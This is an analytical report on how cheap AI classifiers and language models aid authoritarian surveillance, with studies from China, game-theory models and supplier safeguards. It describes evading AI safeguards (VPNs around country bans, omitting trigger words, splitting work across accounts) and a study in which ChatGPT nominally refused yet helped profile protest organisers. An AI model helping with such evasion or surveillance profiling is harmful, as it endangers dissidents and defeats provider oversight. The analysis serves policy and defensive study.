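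*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test in which Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to detect politically sensitive content. Training on more censored posts hardly improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly because people there wrote things that users in China kept to themselves, so free speech abroad can help a government censor its own citizens.

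The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law is less sure that foreign posts help much. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he points out that people in China often write in puns and codes that are uncommon on Western platforms. He says that academic simulations found that extra data did not offset the bias. Both accounts could be right if foreign posts reduce the bias without eliminating it. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that their posts don't teach the censors the codes.

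In an essay for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data cannot solve the problem. The argument is most convincing for models trained mainly on censored text. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one set of word embeddings on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked ideas such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives.

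The open internet contains a great deal of uncensored text, so a general-purpose language model trained on it already has much of what the Twitter posts added. It may still miss a newly invented code word. But once censors noticed the word, they could add it to the prompt in one sentence, so a new code would protect people only until then.

### Rulers who can live with errors

The calibration dilemma assumes that wrongful arrests hurt the ruler. Officials in Xinjiang had orders to detain flagged people unless they could rule out suspicion, and officers kept using Lavender's lists even though a check had reportedly found that about 10% of the names were wrong. Neither case suggests that errors were much of a restraint.

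Frightening people also does not require high precision. Someone deciding whether to organise a protest will want to know how much it raises the risk of punishment. If police punish everyone whom the classifier flags, the increase is

recall − false positive rate

At the looser threshold, organising a protest raises the risk of punishment from 1% to 90%, even though more than 99% of the people punished are not organisers. At the stricter threshold, it raises the risk from 0.01% to 50%. A ruler who cared only about deterrence would choose the looser threshold and accept about 99,000 more wrongful punishments. This reasoning fails if the police punish so many people that staying quiet is no longer much safer than protesting. Xinjiang's police seem to have come closer to that point when they filled arrest quotas with drunks and people they thought lazy.

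Most people can't know these rates and have to go by what they see and hear. In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos says that the power of AI for authoritarian leaders often lies in the belief that it sees everything. He and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and think that people will be less afraid once they know how often the systems fail. But knowing about the failures could also make people more afraid. Someone whose neighbour was arrested for nothing may conclude that any behaviour could set off the system, and stop talking about politics altogether.

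Censorship can also work while missing a lot. ChinaFile describes China's system as a patchwork that remains highly effective even though any part may fail, because "good enough" censorship usually suffices. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed notably from human censors' decisions, but concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

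Profiling can tolerate errors because each user writes many posts. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of the posts by critics and 10% of the posts by everyone else, which is poor performance on a single post. If officials look only at users with at least five flags in 20 posts, they will find 76% of the critics and only 4% of the others. These figures assume the errors are independent from one post to the next. A user whose dialect or sense of humour confuses the classifier would be falsely flagged much more often.

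Hidden opinions may not help the opposition either. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression can leave a dictator less secure, because it hides discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines this idea with a formal model. In the model, severe enough repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. People who don't know how many others share their anger may be reluctant to act first.

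Precision may also improve. In *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT model outperformed four simpler models at predicting which Weibo posts would be censored. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the leaked dataset of news articles described earlier. He told TechCrunch that a language model trained on instructions like those in the dataset would make state control of information significantly more efficient and fine-grained than it is with keyword filters and manual review.

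A second check can help even more than a better model. Suppose a separate check, also with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, is applied to the 100,890 people flagged at the looser threshold. It leaves 810 organisers and about 1,000 others, so precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. A third such check would leave 729 organisers and ten others. If the second check took ten minutes a person, 100 officers could finish it in about a month.

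Real checks would achieve less, because their errors overlap. Any model that uses the same phone records will probably flag a journalist who travels like a courier. Reading his articles would be a better check, if the officer had permission to clear him.

### What evidence would decide?

If wrongful flags harm rulers, governments are likely to raise the threshold for flagging people after complaints, even when no national crisis forces them to, and to discipline officials who submit lists full of innocent people. If rulers don't mind the errors, the threshold is likely to depend mostly on how many officers and cells are available. Internal records of threshold changes and the reasons for them would help show which is true.

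Leaked scores would allow a better test, because researchers could compare people just above a threshold with people just below it, who would be much alike except for what the police did to them. If those above the threshold, or their relatives, were more likely to join later protests, that would support Anastasopoulos and Lian. If they posted less and stayed at home, fear would be the better explanation. The Xinjiang bulletins don't allow this comparison because they cover only people the platform flagged.

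Data on whole cities or regions is less useful here. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that buying more facial-recognition AI reduced later unrest in China. That counts against the idea that errors always backfire, but the police could have reduced unrest either by finding the right people or by frightening everybody.

The data problem would be easier to test. Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with a current general-purpose model, using posts from a crisis that began after the model's training ended. They would need people who know the local slang to label the posts, because comparing the model's results with the censors' deletions would not reveal coded language that both missed.

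## How much does cheap classification add to a state's power to repress?

A ruler who tolerates wrongful arrests still needs people to do the watching. In *AI and Spying* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which shows where people went, whom they met and what they bought, from spying, which shows what they said. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones and payment cards record most of this information automatically. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier, who first made this argument in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), expects AI to remove the need for human listeners. How much that adds to a state's power depends on whether a shortage of people to do this work was holding the state back.

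### Whom does a classifier replace?

The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, is the usual example of surveillance done by people. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 170,000 to 190,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. In 2013, Chinese state media reported that about two million people monitored online opinion for the government and companies, mainly to write reports on it. Employing that many people at the wages ASPI found in 2025 job advertisements for censors would cost $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Classifying the messages of 1.4 billion people with a cheap language model would cost less than $400 million, at the 27 cents per inhabitant calculated earlier.

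Human watchers also cause a ruler problems besides expense. Officials in Xinjiang grew tired and careless, and insiders revealed details of both SKYNET and Lavender. An informer may denounce a neighbour over a private grudge. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, adds that large networks of informers damage social trust and economic growth, and that the bureaucracy needed to run them may threaten the ruler. Xu thinks this is why few dictatorships now rely on such networks.

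A classifier, or a language model working alongside it, can take over only some of this work.

| Work | Can software do it? | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Reading posts and messages | Mostly | Doubtful cases and new slang |
| Listening to calls | Mostly, once software has transcribed them | Dialects with few recordings |
| Writing reports on targets | Mostly | Deciding who matters |
| Informing on friends and colleagues | Only what they write, or say near a microphone | Winning someone's trust |
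| Arresting, questioning and guarding | No | All of it |

A ruler who needs fewer staff can vet them more carefully and pay them better. But each of them may also have access to far more information. One engineer may be able to copy a whole country's records, compared with the few cases a Stasi informer could betray. Some leaks don't need an insider, as when a newsletter writer found the Baidu dataset on an unsecured server.

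### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that automated sorting reduces unrest comes from Chinese police purchases of face recognition. According to MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined almost 3 million procurement contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020.

The researchers could not just compare places with more and less face recognition, because police buy it in response to unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The areas with the most equipment therefore tend to be those that had the most unrest.

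To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on police budgets. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they tested if weather that favours protest led to fewer protests where the police had already bought more face recognition.

| What the authorities had bought | Effect on unrest in favourable weather |
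|---|---|
| Face recognition for the police | One standard deviation more cut it by about a quarter |
| Face recognition and high-resolution cameras together | One standard deviation more cut it by about half |
| Cameras alone | No clear effect |
| Face recognition for other departments | No clear effect |

The last row makes it less likely that the police results merely reflect well-run local governments. The camera rows matter most here because they show that more footage alone had no measurable effect. The reduction appeared only where the police also had software to sort the footage, so the classifier seems to have had an effect beyond that of collecting data.

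The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the researchers' controls included, the margin of error around the one-quarter figure runs from almost nothing to about a half. News reports also miss protests that censors have hidden, but the results were similar for all three kinds of incident, and censors probably don't treat all three alike.

Police departments that bought face-recognition software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the labour argument, at least for work such as looking for faces in a crowd. But the software identifies people without showing what they think. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

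The purchases may affect other countries too. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Fewer handouts, more prisoners

Xu studied what a government does once it can tell determined opponents from moderate critics. A dictator who doesn't know which citizens are determined opponents can try to keep everyone content with clinics, schools and pensions. This may stop moderate critics from joining the opposition, though it will not win over the most determined opponents. If surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less spending on everyone else.

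The test used China's Golden Shield Project, which the police ministry introduced in stages. The first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added keyword searches of websites. About 40 prefectures, the administrative level between county and province, had finished it by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Counties with a finished system then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare spending grew less than elsewhere.

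The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Each of these then had about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year than other counties, against an average of 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. That is only about 63 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, although the database surely misses many cases.

The evidence on spending only partly fits the theory. Xu found 2.4% fewer hospital beds and smaller grain harvests in the pilot counties, but no clear difference in welfare centres or in the number of schoolchildren. Grain is a proxy for farm support, but harvests depend on more than the government's wish to buy support. The gap in prisoners had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

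Beraja and colleagues found less police hiring and Xu found more security spending, but these findings about labour don't necessarily conflict. The studies cover different years, and Xu's figure includes courts but leaves out most of the cost of the surveillance system itself. Both results could also hold at once, because finding more suspects by machine reduces the work of watching people but increases the work of arresting, trying and guarding them.

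### Does being watched keep people quiet?

Surveillance can reduce protest without arrests if people expect to be caught. In a talk summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human agents and found that both deterred people from taking part in politics. The evidence came from an experiment, a nationally representative survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Xu also argued that digital surveillance can expand quickly because it intrudes less on people's lives and so meets little resistance.

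If that is right, a state that replaces informers with software keeps much of the fear but causes somewhat less resentment. Citizens would also be less likely to push back as the software spreads. But these studies concern cameras, databases and keyword searches, and their data predate language models that could read a whole population's messages. They therefore cannot show whether people would write more cautiously if they knew that a machine read everything.

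### A model of repression before protest

Digital technology helps protesters as well as the police. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use game theory to work out which side gains more. They model preventive repression, which is what a government does to keep opponents from organising. Their key assumption is that better technology makes both prevention and organising easier.

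In their simplest version, the government chooses an effort r, which is also the probability that it stops the opposition before it can organise. The opposition chooses an effort p, which is the probability that it brings down the government if prevention fails. The government therefore falls with probability

(1 − r) × p

Effort costs the government r²/(2t) and the opposition p²/(2t), where t is the level of technology. Each side picks the effort that suits it best, given what it expects from the other. The result is

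r = t² / (1 + t²) and p = t / (1 + t²)

| Technology (t) | Prevention succeeds | Opposition's effort | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

At first, better technology makes the government more likely to fall, but beyond a level of about 0.58 it makes the government safer. This is because the government expects more trouble and represses more when organising becomes easier, whereas the opposition tries less hard if repression becomes easier, since it expects to be stopped.

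Another version of the model, in which technology lowers only the government's costs, may fit classifiers better. Dragu and Lupu give face recognition as an example of a tool that may be of little use to an opposition. In this version, the probability that the government falls is 1/(1 + t)², where t is the level of technology. It drops from 44% at t = 0.5 to 4% at t = 4, and no increase in technology helps the opposition. Organisers can also use language models, for example to translate leaflets, but they have less use for a program that sorts millions of strangers.

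In every version, better technology leads to more preventive repression, even when it helps only the opposition. A fall in killings and mass arrests may therefore not be good news, because a government that prevents protests has fewer protesters to kill or arrest.

The model cannot show where any real country stands, because its level of technology has no unit. It also assumes that more repression always stops more opposition. Wrongful arrests never create new enemies in the model, so the calibration dilemma cannot arise. If wrongful arrests do rulers serious harm, the safe end of the table is too optimistic about the government's position.

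### Reading everything

Dragu and Lupu wrote in 2020 that listening to everybody's landline calls would cost a government too much. Schneier expects AI to change this, and to let officials search conversations as they now search location records. Officials could ask who had discussed a subject in the past month or who was planning to attend a protest. After someone acted, they could search old conversations to see whether anyone had told that person to do it.

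Checking every message can catch far more critics than checking a sample. Suppose a critic sends 20 critical messages a year. If censors read one message in a thousand, they have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20. A poor classifier that is run on every message and catches only 30% of critical ones has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 20, if its mistakes are independent.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks a powerful AI might produce a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. In one of his examples, a government could record conversations in the street, without wiretaps, and use AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens. Previously, nobody could have sorted through that much audio. In a later essay, he adds that AI will make the personal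 data governments buy from companies far more revealing.

The remaining limit is access to people's communications. A state has to install microphones to record conversations, and encryption keeps many messages out of reach. Mali's intelligence service and Israel's Unit 8200 intercept calls on a very large scale, so some states have already solved much of this problem. There is no public evidence that a language model reads all of a country's private communications. The list of silent dissenters that Amodei describes is even more speculative, because a classifier needs some sign of dissent, and frightened people learn to leave fewer signs.

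### Screening officials and soldiers

Rulers often fall when their own side stops obeying. According to the United States Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), digital tools make peaceful protest less likely to persuade a regime's supporters to defect. A government could have a model read its officers' messages for signs of doubt and move the doubters away from the capital before a crisis. Amodei imagines an AI that finds pockets of disloyalty and eliminates them before they grow.

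Plotters are hard to find with a classifier because there are few examples to train it on. SKYNET's analysts had seven known couriers to learn from, and most rulers will know of even fewer plotters. Officers also have good reason to sound loyal in writing. Suppose 20 of an army's 200,000 officers are plotting against the ruler, and a classifier finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 18 plotters and about 2,000 loyal officers, and if the ruler dismissed them all, he might provoke some of the loyal ones to conspire against him. He would also have to trust whoever ran the classifier, since a disloyal security chief could clear his friends and flag his rivals.

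In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a larger change, in which advanced AI ends even dictators' dependence on soldiers and civil servants. Amodei likewise argues that autocracies at present need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how cruel they will be. Both arguments concern systems far more capable than a classifier, such as swarms of autonomous drones. A ruler who uses a classifier to choose which soldiers to trust still depends on those soldiers.

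### Automatic refusals

A state can punish people without arresting them by refusing them a job, a loan or a train ticket. Venezuela did something like this with a plain list. Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and in 2004 it used a simple program called Maisanta to send their names to offices throughout the bureaucracy. Xu cites research finding that voters identified as Chávez's opponents then lost 5% of their earnings, and that their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

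These voters had made their opposition known, but a language model could extend such a list to people who had only complained to a friend. It could also remove officials from the process. Under the Golden Shield system, when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the software alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Software could instead block the sale of the ticket, so the police would not have to send anyone.

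For this to work, every office and company has to check people's identities against the list, and officials have to keep it up to date. China's health codes show that a state can build such a system. But refusals are hard to hide, because someone who cannot buy a ticket soon learns that something is wrong. If enough loyal citizens are refused, the government will hear about it.

### Employers, militias and stalkers

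Others besides governments can use cheap classifiers. Schneier expects companies to start spying on conversations for advertising, because once one does, its competitors will find it hard to resist. An employer could search staff messages for people who talk about forming a union. Among private users, employers come closest to having everything needed to sort people and act on the results, since they own the work accounts, know everyone's name and can dismiss them. But they usually cannot see what staff write on personal phones.

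A militia has armed men but seldom has access to phone networks or population registers, so it would probably have to rely on public posts, stolen databases, captured phones or a friendly official. A stalker usually has one target and little need to sort a population. A tool that links an anonymous account to a name would be more useful to him, and Lermen and colleagues made such links for a few dollars an attempt. He may already know the victim well enough to supply the clues the tool needs.

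### Would the state have managed without it?

Sceptics can point out that states repressed people effectively long before they had classifiers. The killers in Rwanda used paper registers, and Chávez's officials needed only a list of voters. Bulgaria registered its Jews, but political decisions determined which of them it deported. Even China's recent controls depend heavily on people. Deng, Demes and Chen describe them in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State* as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

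Good information also doesn't save a government that can't or won't use force. The Stasi was at its largest in the autumn of 1989, when the government it served collapsed. Its officers had files on many of the organisers, but the files were of little use once tens of thousands were marching through Leipzig and the authorities held back from shooting.

The sceptics' case is strongest where everyone already knows who the targets are, as in a village where neighbours know each other's religion. It is weaker for opinions, which people can hide, and for large cities, where police cannot recognise every face. It also doesn't explain why cameras made a clear difference in China only when the police had software to sort the pictures. Where a state already has the data and the police, a shortage of skilled staff may be its main constraint, and language models reduce that shortage. In Mali, one consultant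 with a Claude subscription seems to have been enough to build a nationwide system.

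## What can the companies that supply models prevent?

A company that runs a model on its own servers has several chances to stop a customer like the consultant in Mali. It can turn the customer away, forbid the use in its terms, train the model to refuse, look for suspicious patterns, close the account, alert other companies and warn the people targeted. Governments have found ways around most of these measures.

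### Customer and country checks

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China or Iran, so the officials there who used Claude and ChatGPT should not have had accounts. Anthropic found that some of them used VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. In September 2025 Anthropic began to exclude companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. This makes it harder to buy access through a foreign subsidiary, but it does not cover a contractor who works from a permitted country for a client in one that is not.

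Stricter identity checks would probably work best on large customers, whose business a supplier can look into, but the Malian platform came from a single subscriber. To catch him with an identity check, Anthropic would have had to ask every subscriber who their clients were, and he could truthfully have said that he worked in telecommunications. Country bans also shut out critics living in those countries, some of whom could use a chatbot to translate testimony or write appeals.

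### What do the terms forbid?

All the large suppliers have rules against surveillance, but the rules differ in what they cover.

| Supplier and terms | What they forbid | Room for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Surveillance and profiling without consent, including scoring or building files on activists, journalists and dissidents | Looser terms for selected national security customers |
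| OpenAI, policy of October 2025 | Classifying people by behaviour, personal traits or biometric data; inferring sensitive traits | A separate agreement with the US defence department |
| Google, policy of December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Exceptions where public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Meta, terms for the open-weight Llama 4 | Inferring private or sensitive facts about people without a legal right to do so | US security agencies may use Llama despite its ban on military use |

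OpenAI's wording comes closest to describing a classifier. Read literally, it would also cover a shop that sorts its customers by personality, so OpenAI has to choose which cases to pursue. Meta's wording is the weakest protection against a state, because a government can give itself the legal right by passing its own surveillance law.

Google's AI principles used to go further than its rules for customers. Published in 2018 after staff protested against Google's work on military drone footage, they listed applications that the company would not pursue, including surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight and to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google still bans its customers from monitoring people without consent. But the list had bound Google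 itself, including in contracts it negotiated privately, and the company was able to drop it without anyone else's agreement.

### What does a model refuse?

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested what help with surveillance an ordinary visitor to ChatGPT's website could get in the spring of 2026. They wrote 55 plain requests and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the requests.

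It helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, and with six of seven about physical systems such as camera networks. It helped with only two of seven requests for automated surveillance with little human review, and with four of eleven about disinformation or censorship. Fewer than half of the 55 answers mentioned any legal or ethical concern.

These figures do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent wrote the prompts to show the range of answers the chatbot could produce, so the prompts are not a representative sample. One person judged the answers, and the website did not show which version of the model wrote them.

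Some answers refused a request but still helped with it. In one, ChatGPT declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described the kinds of data a government would combine to find protest organisers. A company that only counts refusals would record that answer as a success.

Hussain and Vincent accept that much of this guidance is already online and that a skilled surveillance engineer would manage without it. They think a state with few engineers gains more, because a chatbot gathers scattered information and answers follow-up questions. The Malian case supports their view, although Claude gave the consultant there far more than guidance and wrote much of the software.

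### Why are single requests hard to judge?

A drinks company might give a model 25 social media posts and ask for each author's age group, region and opinion of a new lemonade. The platform that Anthropic linked to S2T sent much the same request, but replaced the lemonade question with one about political leaning, which pollsters also ask. Whether such a job is market research or a step towards persecution depends on who receives the results and what they do with them, which the model cannot determine from the request.

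A supplier trying to catch bad jobs faces the same base-rate problem as police looking for protest organisers. If bad jobs are as rare as organisers were in that example, a detector with the same error rates at the looser threshold would wrongly flag more than 100 ordinary jobs for every bad one it caught. Refusing every flagged job would anger many paying customers, and checking them by hand would take a large staff, so suppliers have a commercial reason to set the threshold high.

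Companies can train models to refuse the most obvious requests for help with oppression, and Claude has refused some. But an official who knows this can leave the words "dissident" and "control" out of the request.

### Looking for combinations

Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, responded to Anthropic's cases in October 2026 with the article *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). According to a summary by the anoni.net community, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they want suppliers to rely less on obvious keywords and look for accounts that combine several capabilities. The four they name are monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics.

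The earlier odds calculation for gardeners shows why this could work. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a repressive operation, and that accounts use the four capabilities at the following invented rates.

| Capability | Repressive accounts | Other accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors social media | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Locates people | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Infers political views | 60% | 3% | 20 |
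| Profiles vulnerabilities | 40% | 2% | 20 |

If all we know about an account is that it infers political views, the chance that it is repressive is 0.2%. If an account does all four, the likelihood ratios multiply to 40,000 and the chance rises to 80%.

Flagging only accounts that use all four capabilities would miss most of the repressive ones. If the capabilities are independent, only about one repressive account in ten uses all four. Among a million accounts, the supplier would flag about 12, of which 10 were repressive, and miss the other 90 repressive accounts. Flagging accounts with any three would catch more but raise more false alarms. The independence assumption also understates false alarms, because a journalist investigating an extremist network might well use all four capabilities.

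An operation can also divide the work among several accounts or suppliers. Anthropic tries to link such accounts through shared traces. In two of the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, for example, it found that the users connected through the same VPN exit point. To detect such links, a supplier has to keep and compare its customers' conversations, which is the monitoring that worries critics of safety filters.

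### Bans, shared indicators and warnings

Once a supplier is confident of misuse, it can close the account. Anthropic did this in every surveillance case it published, and it caught the S2T platform while the platform was still a pilot. A banned customer loses the supplier's help but keeps any finished software. It can also go elsewhere, as the people behind the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently did after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

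Suppliers can make that harder by sharing indicators, such as account names, web addresses and typical phrases. Anthropic has passed these on to industry partners and authorities in some cases. OpenAI also reported that a user it had already banned was active again, and this tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. The case shows that sharing can work, but it doesn't show how much harm sharing prevents, because the operation had reached no real audience.

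Large customers can also lose access. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Israel's Unit 8200, after The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft relied on the journalists' findings because it does not normally look at its customers' stored content. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data before the cutoff.

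The people targeted often don't find out. Google and Apple warn their own users when they detect state-backed attacks, but someone whose posts an official has pasted into Claude may never have used it. The Citizen Lab researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand. This seems practical for Uyghur groups in Turkey or the organisers of a march in Vancouver. Warning the ten private citizens in China whom Claude's guidance named for "control" would be much harder, since the police might intercept the message, and getting it from a foreign company could put the recipients in more trouble.

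The researchers also want suppliers to treat transnational repression as a separate threat category, publish standardised reports and preserve evidence. Standardised reports would help outsiders compare companies, which they cannot do while each company chooses which cases to report. Preserved records could be used in court years later, if the supplier protects them from theft and from the government they incriminate. By 8 November, the anoni.net community had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

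### Anthropic and the US defence department

All these measures are designed for customers who break the rules. A government that buys openly can instead try to have the rules changed.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was soon using Claude widely for intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic had relaxed its usual policy for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

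In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the defence department (now the Department of War), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials threatened to use a Cold War law to compel Anthropic to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February and called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Anthropic also told the courts that Claude was not yet safe to use in either role.

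The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. It objected to a supplier having final authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the administration's position that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

An internal memorandum also warned that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or weights and stop it from working when the military needed it. It cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it has no remote "kill switch".

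The two sides could agree that mass surveillance is wrong and still disagree about what the contract should say. Governments already buy personal data from companies, and sorting that data with a language model may be legal even if it reveals as much as a wiretap. If it is legal, a promise to obey the law would not rule it out, though a ban on "mass surveillance" might.

In early March the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for products that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. It cancelled its contracts with the company, ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude for defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's estimate that it could lose between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

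The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever the motive. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. They also found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

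Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning has effects well beyond this contract, because the court treated a supplier's control over how its model behaves as a security risk. Suppliers need that control to refuse requests and improve their safeguards, but those that want to sell to the department now have a reason to give up some of it.

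On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

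### Who should set the limits?

The case against letting suppliers decide rests partly on democracy and partly on reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. An army has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, but it can buy from another supplier without declaring the first a danger to national security.

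EFF supported Anthropic in court, but it argues that private negotiations between officials and executives should not determine Americans' exposure to surveillance, and that Congress has failed to pass the necessary safeguards. Emre Kazim, who co-founded a company that sells AI governance software, similarly writes in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025) that suppliers are filling a gap left by lawmakers. He adds that suppliers often cannot see or audit how an agency uses what it has bought.

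Limits set by suppliers have serious weaknesses. Anthropic's disputed clause protected only Americans. Google showed how easily a company can withdraw a promise. A customer may find another supplier, as the Pentagon did when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified systems. Hussain and Vincent describe that agreement as including its own ban on mass domestic surveillance, backed by a requirement that the models run only in the cloud. Whether the ban holds will depend on what OpenAI can see inside a classified system and whether it would risk the treatment Anthropic got.

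In a democracy, the legislature is better placed than a supplier to set minimum limits, because its rules bind every supplier and every agency, and voters can change them. But in this dispute, "elected government" meant a department demanding new contract terms, not a legislature passing a law. Until the legislature acts, a supplier's refusal at least slows the department down and makes the dispute public. No freely elected body will limit a customer like Iran's security forces, so the supplier's limit may be the only one.

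### Models that nobody can switch off

A supplier loses nearly all of these powers once it publishes a model's weights. It cannot see what people ask a downloaded model, or cut off their access by closing an account. Mali's locally run platform, for example, kept working after Anthropic's ban. Users can also train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing requests, though they may not need to for simple labelling.

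Developers can sometimes make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of its training data, but this does not stop people from using a model to find critics of the government. Finding complaints about a governor takes the same reading skill as finding complaints about a hotel, so a developer could not remove one ability without ruining the other.

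Companies can try to prevent misuse through licences. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks Llama's terms, and sue them. This may deter a company that sells openly in countries with independent courts, but it does little to deter a security service. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although the terms banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

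Many open models have no such terms. A Chinese police user claimed his colleagues had tried the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-R1 and most versions of Qwen2.5 come with standard software licences that do not limit how people use them. If one developer tightened its licence, a user who cared about the terms could choose another model.

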